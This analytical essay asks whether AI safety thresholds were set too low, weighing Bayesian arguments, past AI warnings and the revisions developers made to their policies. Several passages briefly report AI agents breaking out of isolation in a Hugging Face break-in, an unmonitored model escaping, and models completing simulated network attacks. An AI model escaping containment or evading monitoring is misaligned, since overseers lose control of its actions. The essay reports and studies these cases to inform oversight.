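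Feynman found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at around one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. The first 24 flights, all without a loss, could not show which estimate was right. By the exact version of the rule of three, they ruled out only a risk above about 12% per flight, at 95% confidence. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost.

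People study the seal damage that preceded the Challenger launch because a disaster followed, and they forget the many odd readings that led to nothing, so the case doesn't show that every near miss is followed by a catastrophe. But the engineers had a record of partial failures that they could have analysed before the launch, and it was far more informative than the count of safe landings.

AI developers have begun to collect records of near misses. In the break-in at Hugging Face, the failure of the agents' isolation is more informative than the limited damage they did.

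### Three conditions for a claim of prevention

These cases suggest that anyone who says their precautions prevented a disaster should be able to produce three kinds of evidence. The first is an account of how the harm would have happened, with each step tested. The second is a record of what the intervention changed. The third is a comparison with what happens without the intervention, based on a trial, an unprotected group or a model that others have checked.

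| Condition | Ozone treaty | Y2K repairs | Safeguards after AI biological triggers | Safeguards after AI cyber triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Yes, tested in the laboratory and the atmosphere | Yes for particular systems, no for a general collapse | Partly: large help on paper, little in the one large laboratory trial | Yes for break-ins, no for mass casualties |
| Record of the intervention | Yes: production and chlorine levels | Good lists of repairs, poor accounts of their value | Refusals and bans, but no confirmed attacker | Refusals and bans, including real attackers stopped partway |
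| Comparison without it | A checked model of the atmosphere | Clock tests, and countries that were only partly unprotected | Open-weight models, for a short time | Tests with safeguards off, and open-weight models |

The biological safeguards are weakest on the first condition. In the Active Site trial, mid-2025 models with their filters off barely helped novices finish the work, so for those models a link in the chain was missing. Anthropic thinks Claude Fable 5 could give significant help, so the link may now exist, but nobody has published a laboratory trial that shows it. The cyber safeguards do better on this condition, because testers have watched models break into networks and criminals already use AI agents. However, the step from a break-in to mass deaths remains untested.

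On the second condition, developers can report when they switched on a filter and how many accounts they banned. A Y2K team could also name the fault it had removed. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a case in which a safeguard stopped someone who had the intent, skill and materials for an attack. No developer has published such a case for a biological weapon.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Switching off a model's safeguards in a test resembles moving a clock forward, since both show what a system does without protection. But every computer was certain to reach 1 January 2000, so the clock test reproduced the whole event. A test without safeguards shows what a model would do for an attacker, but not whether anyone will attempt an attack. Open-weight models test that in the real world, but the capable ones are still new, and they have a version of the Naples problem because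 outside barriers also protect against their users.

A claim of prevention that fails these conditions is unproven but may still be true. People who say that the threshold was too low are also claiming that there would have been no catastrophe without safeguards, and they need the same comparison to support it. Quiggin could use Italy for that comparison. A critic of the biological thresholds would need capable models in wide use without safeguards, and some sign that people had seriously tried to do harm with them.

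## The record of AI warnings: "the predicted catastrophes never arrived"

Many sceptics point out that the people who give the warnings have raised the alarm about one AI model after another, and no catastrophe has followed. They conclude that the public should discount the next alarm, and the triggers along with it. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at a conference in December 2024 that people were starting to discount the predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

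### The case for discounting the next alarm

The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, treats fear of AI as the latest in a century of similar fears. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that he didn't believe anything could prevent it. Mueller finds today's alarmists more guarded. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can claim to have been "90 percent right" if humanity survives.

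Others suspect the motives behind the warnings. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI scares attract investors, and in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* he sums up the AI companies' routine as "scare, hype, release". In 2019 OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2, then released it. Some of the people responsible went on to lead Anthropic, which in 2026 withheld Claude Mythos as too dangerous and released it with added safeguards two months later.

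In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology changes the world only when people put it to use, which takes decades. That would be a reason to expect the warnings to fail. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around it. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests what language models are good at, so the score is weak evidence that a model can practise law. Test scores may be weak evidence of a coming disaster for the same reason.

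The argument about slow adoption applies more to hospitals than to criminals. Much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from regulators and cautious organisations. Neither slows attackers, as the recent rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks suggests.

Sceptics can argue that AI warnings are weak evidence without claiming that AI is safe. By Bayes' rule, an alarm is evidence of danger only if it is more likely when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company raises the alarm about 90% of its dangerous models and 80% of its harmless ones. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, which raises a 10% probability of danger to about 11%. If the company raised the alarm about every model, the ratio would be 1 and people could ignore its alarms.

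But a worthless alarm isn't evidence of safety either. In Aesop's fable, the boy lies about the wolf until nobody listens, and then the wolf comes. The villagers would have done better to check the hillside themselves. Outsiders can sometimes check the evidence for an AI warning, and they rely less on the warner's reputation when they can check more of it. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that the evidence behind the 2026 alarm included thousands of flaws that Mythos had found in operating systems and browsers.

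### What the warners said

Sceptics' lists of failed alarms often mix predictions with precautions. A parent who locks up the bleach isn't predicting a poisoning, and a year without one doesn't make the lock a mistake. The lock was a mistake only if it caused more trouble than the risk justified. A proposed rule is a precaution that someone wants other people to take. The table sorts the four AI cases that come up most often.

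| Case | What people said or did | Kind of warning | Did it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months | Precaution | No forecast of catastrophe to fail; modest misuse came years later, with better models |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Asked for six months without training models beyond GPT-4 | Proposed rule | Companies ignored it; it contained no forecast of catastrophe |
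| Computing limit of 10²³ operations, 2023 | Asked for audits and strict security above the limit | Proposed rule | Yes, as a marker of danger: harmless models were already above it |
| Deepfakes in the 2024 elections | "Train wreck", "atomic bomb" | Prediction | Yes, in its strong form |

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced that GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, but released only a version about 8% of its size. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company listed misuses it could imagine, such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the announcement, although Marcus and The Decoder both repeat the popular story that OpenAI described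 the full model that way.

Many researchers thought even this was too much. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction from academics who worked on language. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity, much as Marcus now says of Anthropic.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) said the company planned to release the full model within months but might change its mind if people misused the August version. OpenAI released the full model in November, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was weak evidence about the full model, because the public had not yet had access to it. A survey gave a better reason for release, since people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility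 and the August version's 6.72. Withholding the full model therefore gave them little extra protection.

OpenAI also said in November that misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably, and it did. By June 2025 the company's threat reports described comment spam and covert political influence, both close to what it had imagined in 2019. OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but acted on a model too weak to cause much of it, so the episode is a fair example of a threshold set too low. But OpenAI had been worried about spam and fake news, so this was hardly a failed prediction of catastrophe.

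### The pause letter and the limit on computing power

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The institute asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and wanted companies to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable. The letter gave no date or probability for a catastrophe. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that it might be wrong even to think that AI could soon match the best humans at almost everything.

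Marcus was among the signatories, and he explained in *A temporary pause on training* that people should proceed with caution until they better understood the risks and benefits. Two months later, he did not sign a statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction" from AI, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He evidently distinguished asking for caution from endorsing a warning of extinction.

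No company paused, and Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected any to. Developers have since trained many models more powerful than GPT-4 without causing a catastrophe. If any signatory privately thought the next few models would probably be disastrous, this is strong evidence that they were wrong. It doesn't show that a pause would have been useless, because the signatories wanted companies to spend the six months agreeing on safety rules, which might have helped with later models.

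Marcus had complained that nobody could say what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested measuring the computation used in training, and other organisations proposed exact limits. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, defined a class of models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It thought a model in this class could threaten humanity's existence if its goals seriously conflicted with its developers' intentions. It recommended outside audits, strict security, and a commitment to pause or withdraw any model that the developer could not prove "absolutely trustworthy".

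Models had already passed the lower limit before the proposal appeared. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Meta's Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and learned from two trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Meta had released it for download that summer. OpenAI's GPT-3 had passed the limit in 2020.

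The rule set its threshold in the wrong place, though a rule can't itself be false. Nothing suggests that Llama 2 or GPT-3 came close to threatening humanity. Of the four cases, this one most resembles the complaint that developers set their biological thresholds too low, because the rule and those thresholds both used an easily measured number as a proxy for a danger that was hard to measure.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

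In April 2023 Marcus said that the 2024 American election was "going to be a train wreck" and called this his most immediate concern. He expected the public to see so many fake stories that people would no longer believe anything (Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023)). Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

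In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that the magazine WIRED had recorded. In half the cases, nobody was trying to deceive voters. One candidate with laryngitis had openly used a copy of his voice to speak at events, and journalists in Venezuela had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. For the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the same deception without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a photo editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case. In the United States, fakes made without AI were seven times as common as those made with it.

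The best-known AI fake was a phone call in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. It reached up to 20,000 voters. A magician told reporters he had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1 (PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*). The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had changed any election result. Simon and Altay (2025) likewise concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the predicted outsized effects did not happen.

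All these counts miss fakes that nobody recorded. A second list, from the German Marshall Fund, has 133 entries. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes an archive its researchers started because so little evidence existed on how widely campaigns use AI. People could have missed small effects, but they would have noticed a flood of fakes that left voters unable to believe anything. The absence of such a flood is good evidence that the strong prediction was wrong.

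When Meta released an earlier Llama model in 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that no wave of misinformation would follow, because AI makes lies easier to produce but not easier to spread. They also argue that people mostly accept lies that fit what they already believe, and that a crude fake is enough to convince them.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives another explanation. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational risks. The consultant behind the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact notes that nobody repeated the stunt. If fear of punishment deterred others, a safeguard outside the AI companies helped prevent the predicted harm. So even the clearest failed prediction on the list doesn't show whether the danger was small or people contained it.

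### Warnings that are not yet due

The first reply to the sceptics is that few people predicted a catastrophe by a date that has passed. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, expected machines smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2043.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, quotes both men and rejects the idea. He says he has never seen anyone explain convincingly how even a superintelligent machine would kill every last person. This objection doesn't depend on the absence of a catastrophe so far, which adds almost no support to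 his view. If the risk were 10%, spread evenly over ten years, humanity would still have had a 99.7% chance of surviving to December 2026.

Sceptics also make some forecasts sound more overdue than they are. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, gave 2027 as the most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. That was the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches humans in every area, whereas the AI kills everyone in mid-2030 in the passage Pinker quotes. Alexander also personally estimates a chance of between one in five and one in three that AI will wipe out humanity. Pinker's criticism of this estimate is stronger, because it has no date and so no number of quiet years could refute it.

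### Lists that leave out the true alarms

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". Its examples include 1960s predictions of famine. At a public debate in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, listed similar fears, including that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 km/h.

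A list made up only of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false. Because of this survivorship bias, the list would look the same whether 99% of all alarms were false or only 50%. A fair count would also include the chemists' warning in 1974 that spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, the engineers' advice against launching Challenger, and the programmer's report of the weakness in PHP two years before attackers used it.

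Some predictions on the lists also look less false on inspection. European civilisation survived the Second World War, and armies hardly used the poison gas that people had feared, but tens of millions of Europeans died. Farmers avoided some of the famines predicted in the 1960s by planting more productive crops, which is another example of the prevention paradox. Mueller himself approves of a New York Times editorial that says "human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If people restrained nuclear weapons, that is a reason to listen to alarms, because people have to hear about a danger before they can decide to restrain it.

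Sceptics are probably right that most alarms about new technology are false, but how much that matters depends on how serious the true ones are. If one alarm in twenty were true and as serious as the ozone warning, all twenty would be worth investigating.

### What a precaution implies

The defence that "it was only a precaution" has limits, because nobody should demand an expensive precaution against a danger they consider negligible. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. It is worth having only if

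**½ × chance of the disaster × $1 trillion > $1 billion**

which means a chance above 0.2%. People who support the rule on these terms have committed themselves to at least that figure, whether or not they state it. Critics can then ask where it came from.

Supporting a rule often commits someone only to a probability of catastrophe that is too small for a quiet period to test. If the possible damage is $100 trillion, the rule pays for itself at a probability of 0.002%, and even a lifetime without a catastrophe would be little evidence against a probability that small. Someone who cares about human extinction can justify almost any precaution this way. Critics do better to ask whether the precaution would reduce the risk and how else the money could be used.

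A vague warning becomes easier to test as more models cross the proposed threshold. If each model above 10²³ operations had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be only a 5% chance that 300 such models would cause none. Someone who proposes a limit and keeps it unchanged as harmless models accumulate above it should publicly explain why.

Someone who gives a vague warning also earns no credit when things go badly. In August 2024 Hany Farid, an expert on faked images, wrote that AI misinformation "will definitely impact the 2024 election" but that nobody knew how much (Farid and McIsaac (2024), in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*). A single robocall was enough to make that true, whether or not Farid understood the danger, so readers cannot use the prediction to assess his judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay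 has a milder form of the same weakness. They say they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, but they gave no probabilities.

### How to score a warner

A 10% forecast can embarrass the person who made it, contrary to Mueller's claim. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

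| Stated chance of catastrophe | Penalty if none happens | Penalty if one happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If humanity survives the decade, a forecaster who put the chance of extinction at 10% gets a worse Brier score than one who said 1%, though both penalties are small. Over many forecasts, people get the best average score by stating the probability they believe. When the true chance is 10%, forecasting 10% gives an average penalty of 0.090, and forecasting 1% gives 0.098.

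One decade without a catastrophe can't distinguish a well-calibrated forecaster from a badly calibrated one, but many forecasts can. If somebody gave a 10% chance to each of 30 unrelated disasters and none happened, they would look badly calibrated, because the chance of that would be only about 4% if their forecasts were right. If 30 people each gave a 10% chance to the same disaster, sceptics could count its absence only once. Nobody would survive to record human extinction, so the record of extinction forecasts can only ever favour the sceptics.

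The audit above changes how much the past record should lower belief in new AI alarms. Suppose a listener starts out believing that one alarm in ten is true, as firmly as if they had seen ten alarms and one had been true. Four more false alarms would lower that estimate to one in 14, or about 7%. If only the election forecasts were failed predictions, the estimate would fall to one in 11, or about 9%.

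A failed prediction should also count against whoever made it, on the subject they were wrong about. If "train wreck" meant a 90% chance and Kapoor and Narayanan would have said 10%, someone who had trusted both sides equally about AI and elections should now favour Kapoor and Narayanan by nine to one. The failure has little bearing on a virologist's estimate of an epidemic. It would also be odd to hold it against people who fear extinction, since the forecast came from Marcus, one of their best-known critics. Marcus still gives warnings. In October 2026 he said that AI would lead to loss of life, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026).

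A failed warning about one subject is a reason to doubt warnings about another if they rely on the same reasoning. The people who feared GPT-2 and election deepfakes saw that a model could produce something harmful but paid too little attention to the remaining steps, such as getting anyone to believe it. Those who treated a virology test score as a sign that novices could make a virus reasoned the same way, and the results of the Active Site trial counted against that inference. A warning that relies on a test score alone therefore deserves less weight, whoever gives it.

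People who warn about AI can make their warnings harder to dismiss by predicting something that others can check soon. For example, if Anthropic predicted how many more novices would succeed in a laboratory with Claude Fable 5's help, a trial could show within months whether it was right. A correct prediction would earn Anthropic more trust than another warning.

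## How the authors of thresholds have revised them, and why

When developers change their thresholds, the reasons they give show what they think they have learned. A company that took the absence of a catastrophe as proof that a threshold was too low could raise it and say so. In its record of changes from 2023 to July 2026, Anthropic never gives that absence as a reason. OpenAI is rewriting its policy partly because of harm that occurred.

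### Old wording and new

In October 2024, before models had met any of the triggers discussed so far, Anthropic came closest to admitting that a threshold was too low. Its first policy had required stronger protections for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which calls for more testing and faster preparation. In the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but later decided that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3. It cited neither a test result nor a period without harm as a reason for the change.

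| Threshold and date of change | Before | After | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, self-copying models, October 2024 | Stronger protections | More testing | The abilities did not need stronger protections |
| OpenAI, persuasion, April 2025 | Critical if a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest | No threshold | Outside its definition of severe harm |
| Anthropic, help for people with basic training, February 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | None for dropping the other two kinds |
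| Anthropic, cyberattacks, February 2026 | Under assessment, with no threshold defined | No category | None |
| Anthropic, AI research, February 2026 | A model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | AI could double the pace of AI progress | For later rewording: hard to define |
| Anthropic, help for expert teams, May 2026 | Substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme (2025 wording) | A model could replace one of a few hundred leading specialists | Closer to the danger it has in mind |

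Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, described cyber abilities, such as enabling an amateur to carry out a severe attack. The September 2025 version, which Anterola and colleagues quote, refers instead to expected harm "at severe scale". It puts no number on "severe", so nobody can work out how many years without such harm would count as evidence against it.

The threshold for novices seeking biological weapons, which sceptics call too low more often than any other, has hardly changed. Anthropic also no longer leaves open the possibility of returning to lighter protections, and now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

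### Changes without a stated reason

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund find no explanation for the removal of radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's definition of a catastrophic risk supports this suggestion, because it covers the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or to the stability of global systems, and most cyberattacks are far less severe.

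The timing was still unfortunate, because Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026 and two models became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network that April. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. Anthropic withheld Mythos even though no cyber threshold required it to.

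In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects more revisions. He thinks Anthropic will change or find a way to ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and will treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't. If he is right, a threshold's exact wording matters less than the judgement of the people applying it, and outsiders have less to hold them to.

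It can be hard to tell whether a company revised a threshold to correct it or to avoid its requirements, as with Anthropic's AI research threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do everything an entry-level researcher does, but that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, its new policy dropped this threshold and kept only the higher one, about the pace of progress. Anthropic had already begun voluntarily publishing reports on the same risks, so the public lost less than the change suggests.

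Models did not stay below the higher threshold for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold. The company based this on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold by itself. A threshold that a company can meet by forecast is meant to be met before the harm occurs, so a lack of harm at that point does not indicate a mistake.

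### Competition, incentives and the grey zone

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 mainly because of competition. Its earlier policies implied that it would stop developing a model if it could not make the risks acceptable. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the stronger protections are now in the second group. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Under its own policy, OpenAI also takes other developers' behaviour into account when judging the risk that its model adds.

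This argument is about rivals, and a company can believe that a danger is as large as ever and still conclude that stopping alone would not reduce it. The rewrite is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic thought its thresholds were too low. On 30 November 2026, nine months after giving up the implied promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

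Incentives were another reason. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers years of expensive work, the people who decide have a motive to find that it hasn't. In a smaller change in May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic decided that the standard did not have to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause that. The reasoning is sound, but because Anthropic relaxed the standard days before having to meet it, the company will struggle to prove that the deadline did not influence the decision.

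Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, comes closest to arguing from the absence of catastrophe. He led the rewrite of the policy at Anthropic, so he was defending his own work. He writes that Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after efforts that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this situation a "grey zone" and thinks a company could stay in it for a long time.

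Karnofsky found the evidence from research wanting, and he does not mention the lack of attacks. But anyone trying to learn from that lack is also in the grey zone he describes, where no one can rule out the danger or show that it exists. A company that triggers its safeguards as soon as it can't rule out danger will often do so years before anyone can show that the danger exists, if it does. Karnofsky concludes that a company that stopped work alone at that point would mostly look as if it were crying wolf. He is also unsure whether Anthropic's effort to resist jailbreaks was worth it, though he doubts the company would have achieved as much without the policy.

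Some of the changes in the table reflect second thoughts about which harms matter, some are attempts to define those harms better, and some have no stated reason. None is justified by a measurement showing low risk or by better safeguards. For example, no company argued that its filters now worked so well that it could let models become more capable before adding more safeguards.

### OpenAI's rewrite after the break-in

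OpenAI said it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, who quotes this reason in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found it unconvincing. The reason would apply whether or not deepfakes had changed the 2024 elections, so OpenAI was not relying on their failure to do so.

The next rewrite goes in the other direction. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two main reasons for changing the company's framework: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules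 post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) notes that most of the framework's critical thresholds date from 2023. OpenAI had published no replacement by early December.

Before the new text was ready, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and required monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. One incident with limited damage therefore changed the company's rules more than a year without catastrophe changed anyone's. Bayes' rule supports at least the direction of that difference, because a containment failure is much less likely if containment is good.

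### The models that the US government withdrew

Governments can act on their own thresholds, even unstated ones. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare described the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

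Withdrawing a model and then restoring it is, in principle, an experiment. If the models had been adding to some harm, that harm should have fallen during the 19 days they were unavailable and then risen again. For biological catastrophe, the drop would be too small to detect. At the forecasters' rates of 1.5% and 0.3% a year, removing all the added risk for 19 days would have had only about a 0.06% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Hacking is frequent enough for a drop to be visible, but attackers could have switched to other models in the meantime.

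Outsiders could learn more from the decision to restore the models than from anything that happened afterwards, if they knew the reasons for it. Officials might have tested the models and found less danger than they feared, Anthropic might have added protections, or the withdrawal might have become too costly to continue. Only the first reason would suggest that the government had set its bar too low. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Without the test results, the restoration shows that the government changed its decision but provides very little evidence about the danger.

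### Working back from a tolerable risk

Koessler and colleagues recommend working back from a tolerable risk to a capability threshold. This method also suits revising a threshold. The threshold then changes only if people have decided to tolerate a different amount of risk or have new evidence about one of the steps between capability and harm.

An invented example shows the calculation for biology. Suppose society will tolerate an extra 100 expected deaths a year from AI-assisted attacks, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Then

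**largest tolerable rise in the chance of success = 100 ÷ (attempts per year × 10,000)**

If there were one attempt every four years, a model could raise the chance of success by up to four percentage points. With one every 120 years, expected deaths would be only 83 a year even if the model guaranteed success, so no threshold would be needed. Righetti's count of past cases among people with science degrees is compatible with both rates. Even if the limit were four points, a trial the size of Active Site's could not reliably detect a rise of that size.

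Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the method in July 2026. For biology they met the same obstacle and proposed no threshold.

For hacking, they proposed a provisional minimum threshold, under which a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete AISI's simulated network attack from start to finish with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. The budget matters because models succeed more often when they can use more computing, and AISI saw no sign of this levelling off. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both crossed the proposed threshold in April 2026, two months after OpenAI first treated a model as High, so by this measure OpenAI's trigger came slightly early.

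Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to keep a single lucky run from deciding the result. But with the exact interval they chose, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so a single success still satisfies the rule. Requiring at least three successes, for example, would do what they intended.

They also estimated that, to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows. This implies that an unrestricted public release would add about $67 billion of damage a year, though the figure is only illustrative.

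But Anterola and colleagues set the threshold at the point where models went from never finishing the attack to sometimes finishing it, rather than deriving it from this calculation. They say the choice would stand even if the damage estimates changed. This capability threshold is useful because it is clear and checkable, but nobody has yet derived a threshold for hacking from a level of tolerable risk either.

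### Raising the threshold or keeping it

After a quiet period, a developer still has to decide whether to keep its threshold or raise it. If it keeps one that is too low, it pays for safeguards nobody needs, but if it raises one that was right, it removes protection against a real danger. The better choice depends on how bad each mistake would be and how likely the danger is to be real.

The following figures are illustrative, apart from the forecasters' rates. Safeguards cost $200 million a year. A catastrophe costs $1 trillion, or 100,000 deaths at $10 million each. If the danger is real, the safeguards lower the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.4%, which is worth $11 billion a year. If it isn't, they achieve nothing. Keeping them is the better choice if

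**probability that the danger is real × $11 billion > $200 million**

which means a probability above 1.8%. Someone who began at 50% would be at 49.96% after twenty quiet months with the safeguards running. Getting from 50% to 1.8% by waiting would take about 4,000 years, because safeguards this good make a dangerous world look almost exactly like a safe one.

That example overstates the benefit of one developer's safeguards, since the forecasters' 0.4% covers more than one developer's protections. Suppose one developer's filters achieve only a twentieth of the benefit, because most attackers would use another model or fail for other reasons. The benefit falls to $550 million a year, and the developer should keep the filters only if it gives the danger a probability above 36%. Twenty months without a catastrophe would lower that probability only from 50% to 49.5%, so the developer should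 still keep them. Reaching 36% would take almost 50 years without a catastrophe. A laboratory trial as unfavourable to the claim of danger as Active Site's, with a likelihood ratio of 6.5, would lower the probability from 50% to 13% within weeks. Raising the threshold would then be reasonable for the models in the trial.

False alarms can also cost more than the safeguards themselves. If the filters delayed medical research worth $1 billion a year, the total cost would be $1.2 billion. In the second case, the filters would then not be worth keeping even if the danger were certain. A developer in that position should look for cheaper protections or give vetted researchers access, and would have had good reason to do so on the first day.

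Instead of raising a threshold it has come to doubt, or leaving everything as it is, a company can keep the threshold and make the required response less demanding. Anthropic did this in 2024 with its threshold for self-copying models, so that reaching it set off more testing. The company still gets a warning when a model reaches the threshold. But if responses are weakened repeatedly, crossing a threshold could eventually have no consequences.

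Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. He wants a much higher bar for loosening them, especially when a company is about to release a model that the old rule would delay. Karnofsky worries more about the opposite mistake, that a company will spend effort obeying a rule that no longer reduces risk. A company could address both concerns by stating, when it sets a threshold, what result would lead it to raise the threshold, such as a trial of a given size in which novices with the model do no better than novices without it. This would let the company correct a mistake without deciding which evidence counts after seeing the results.
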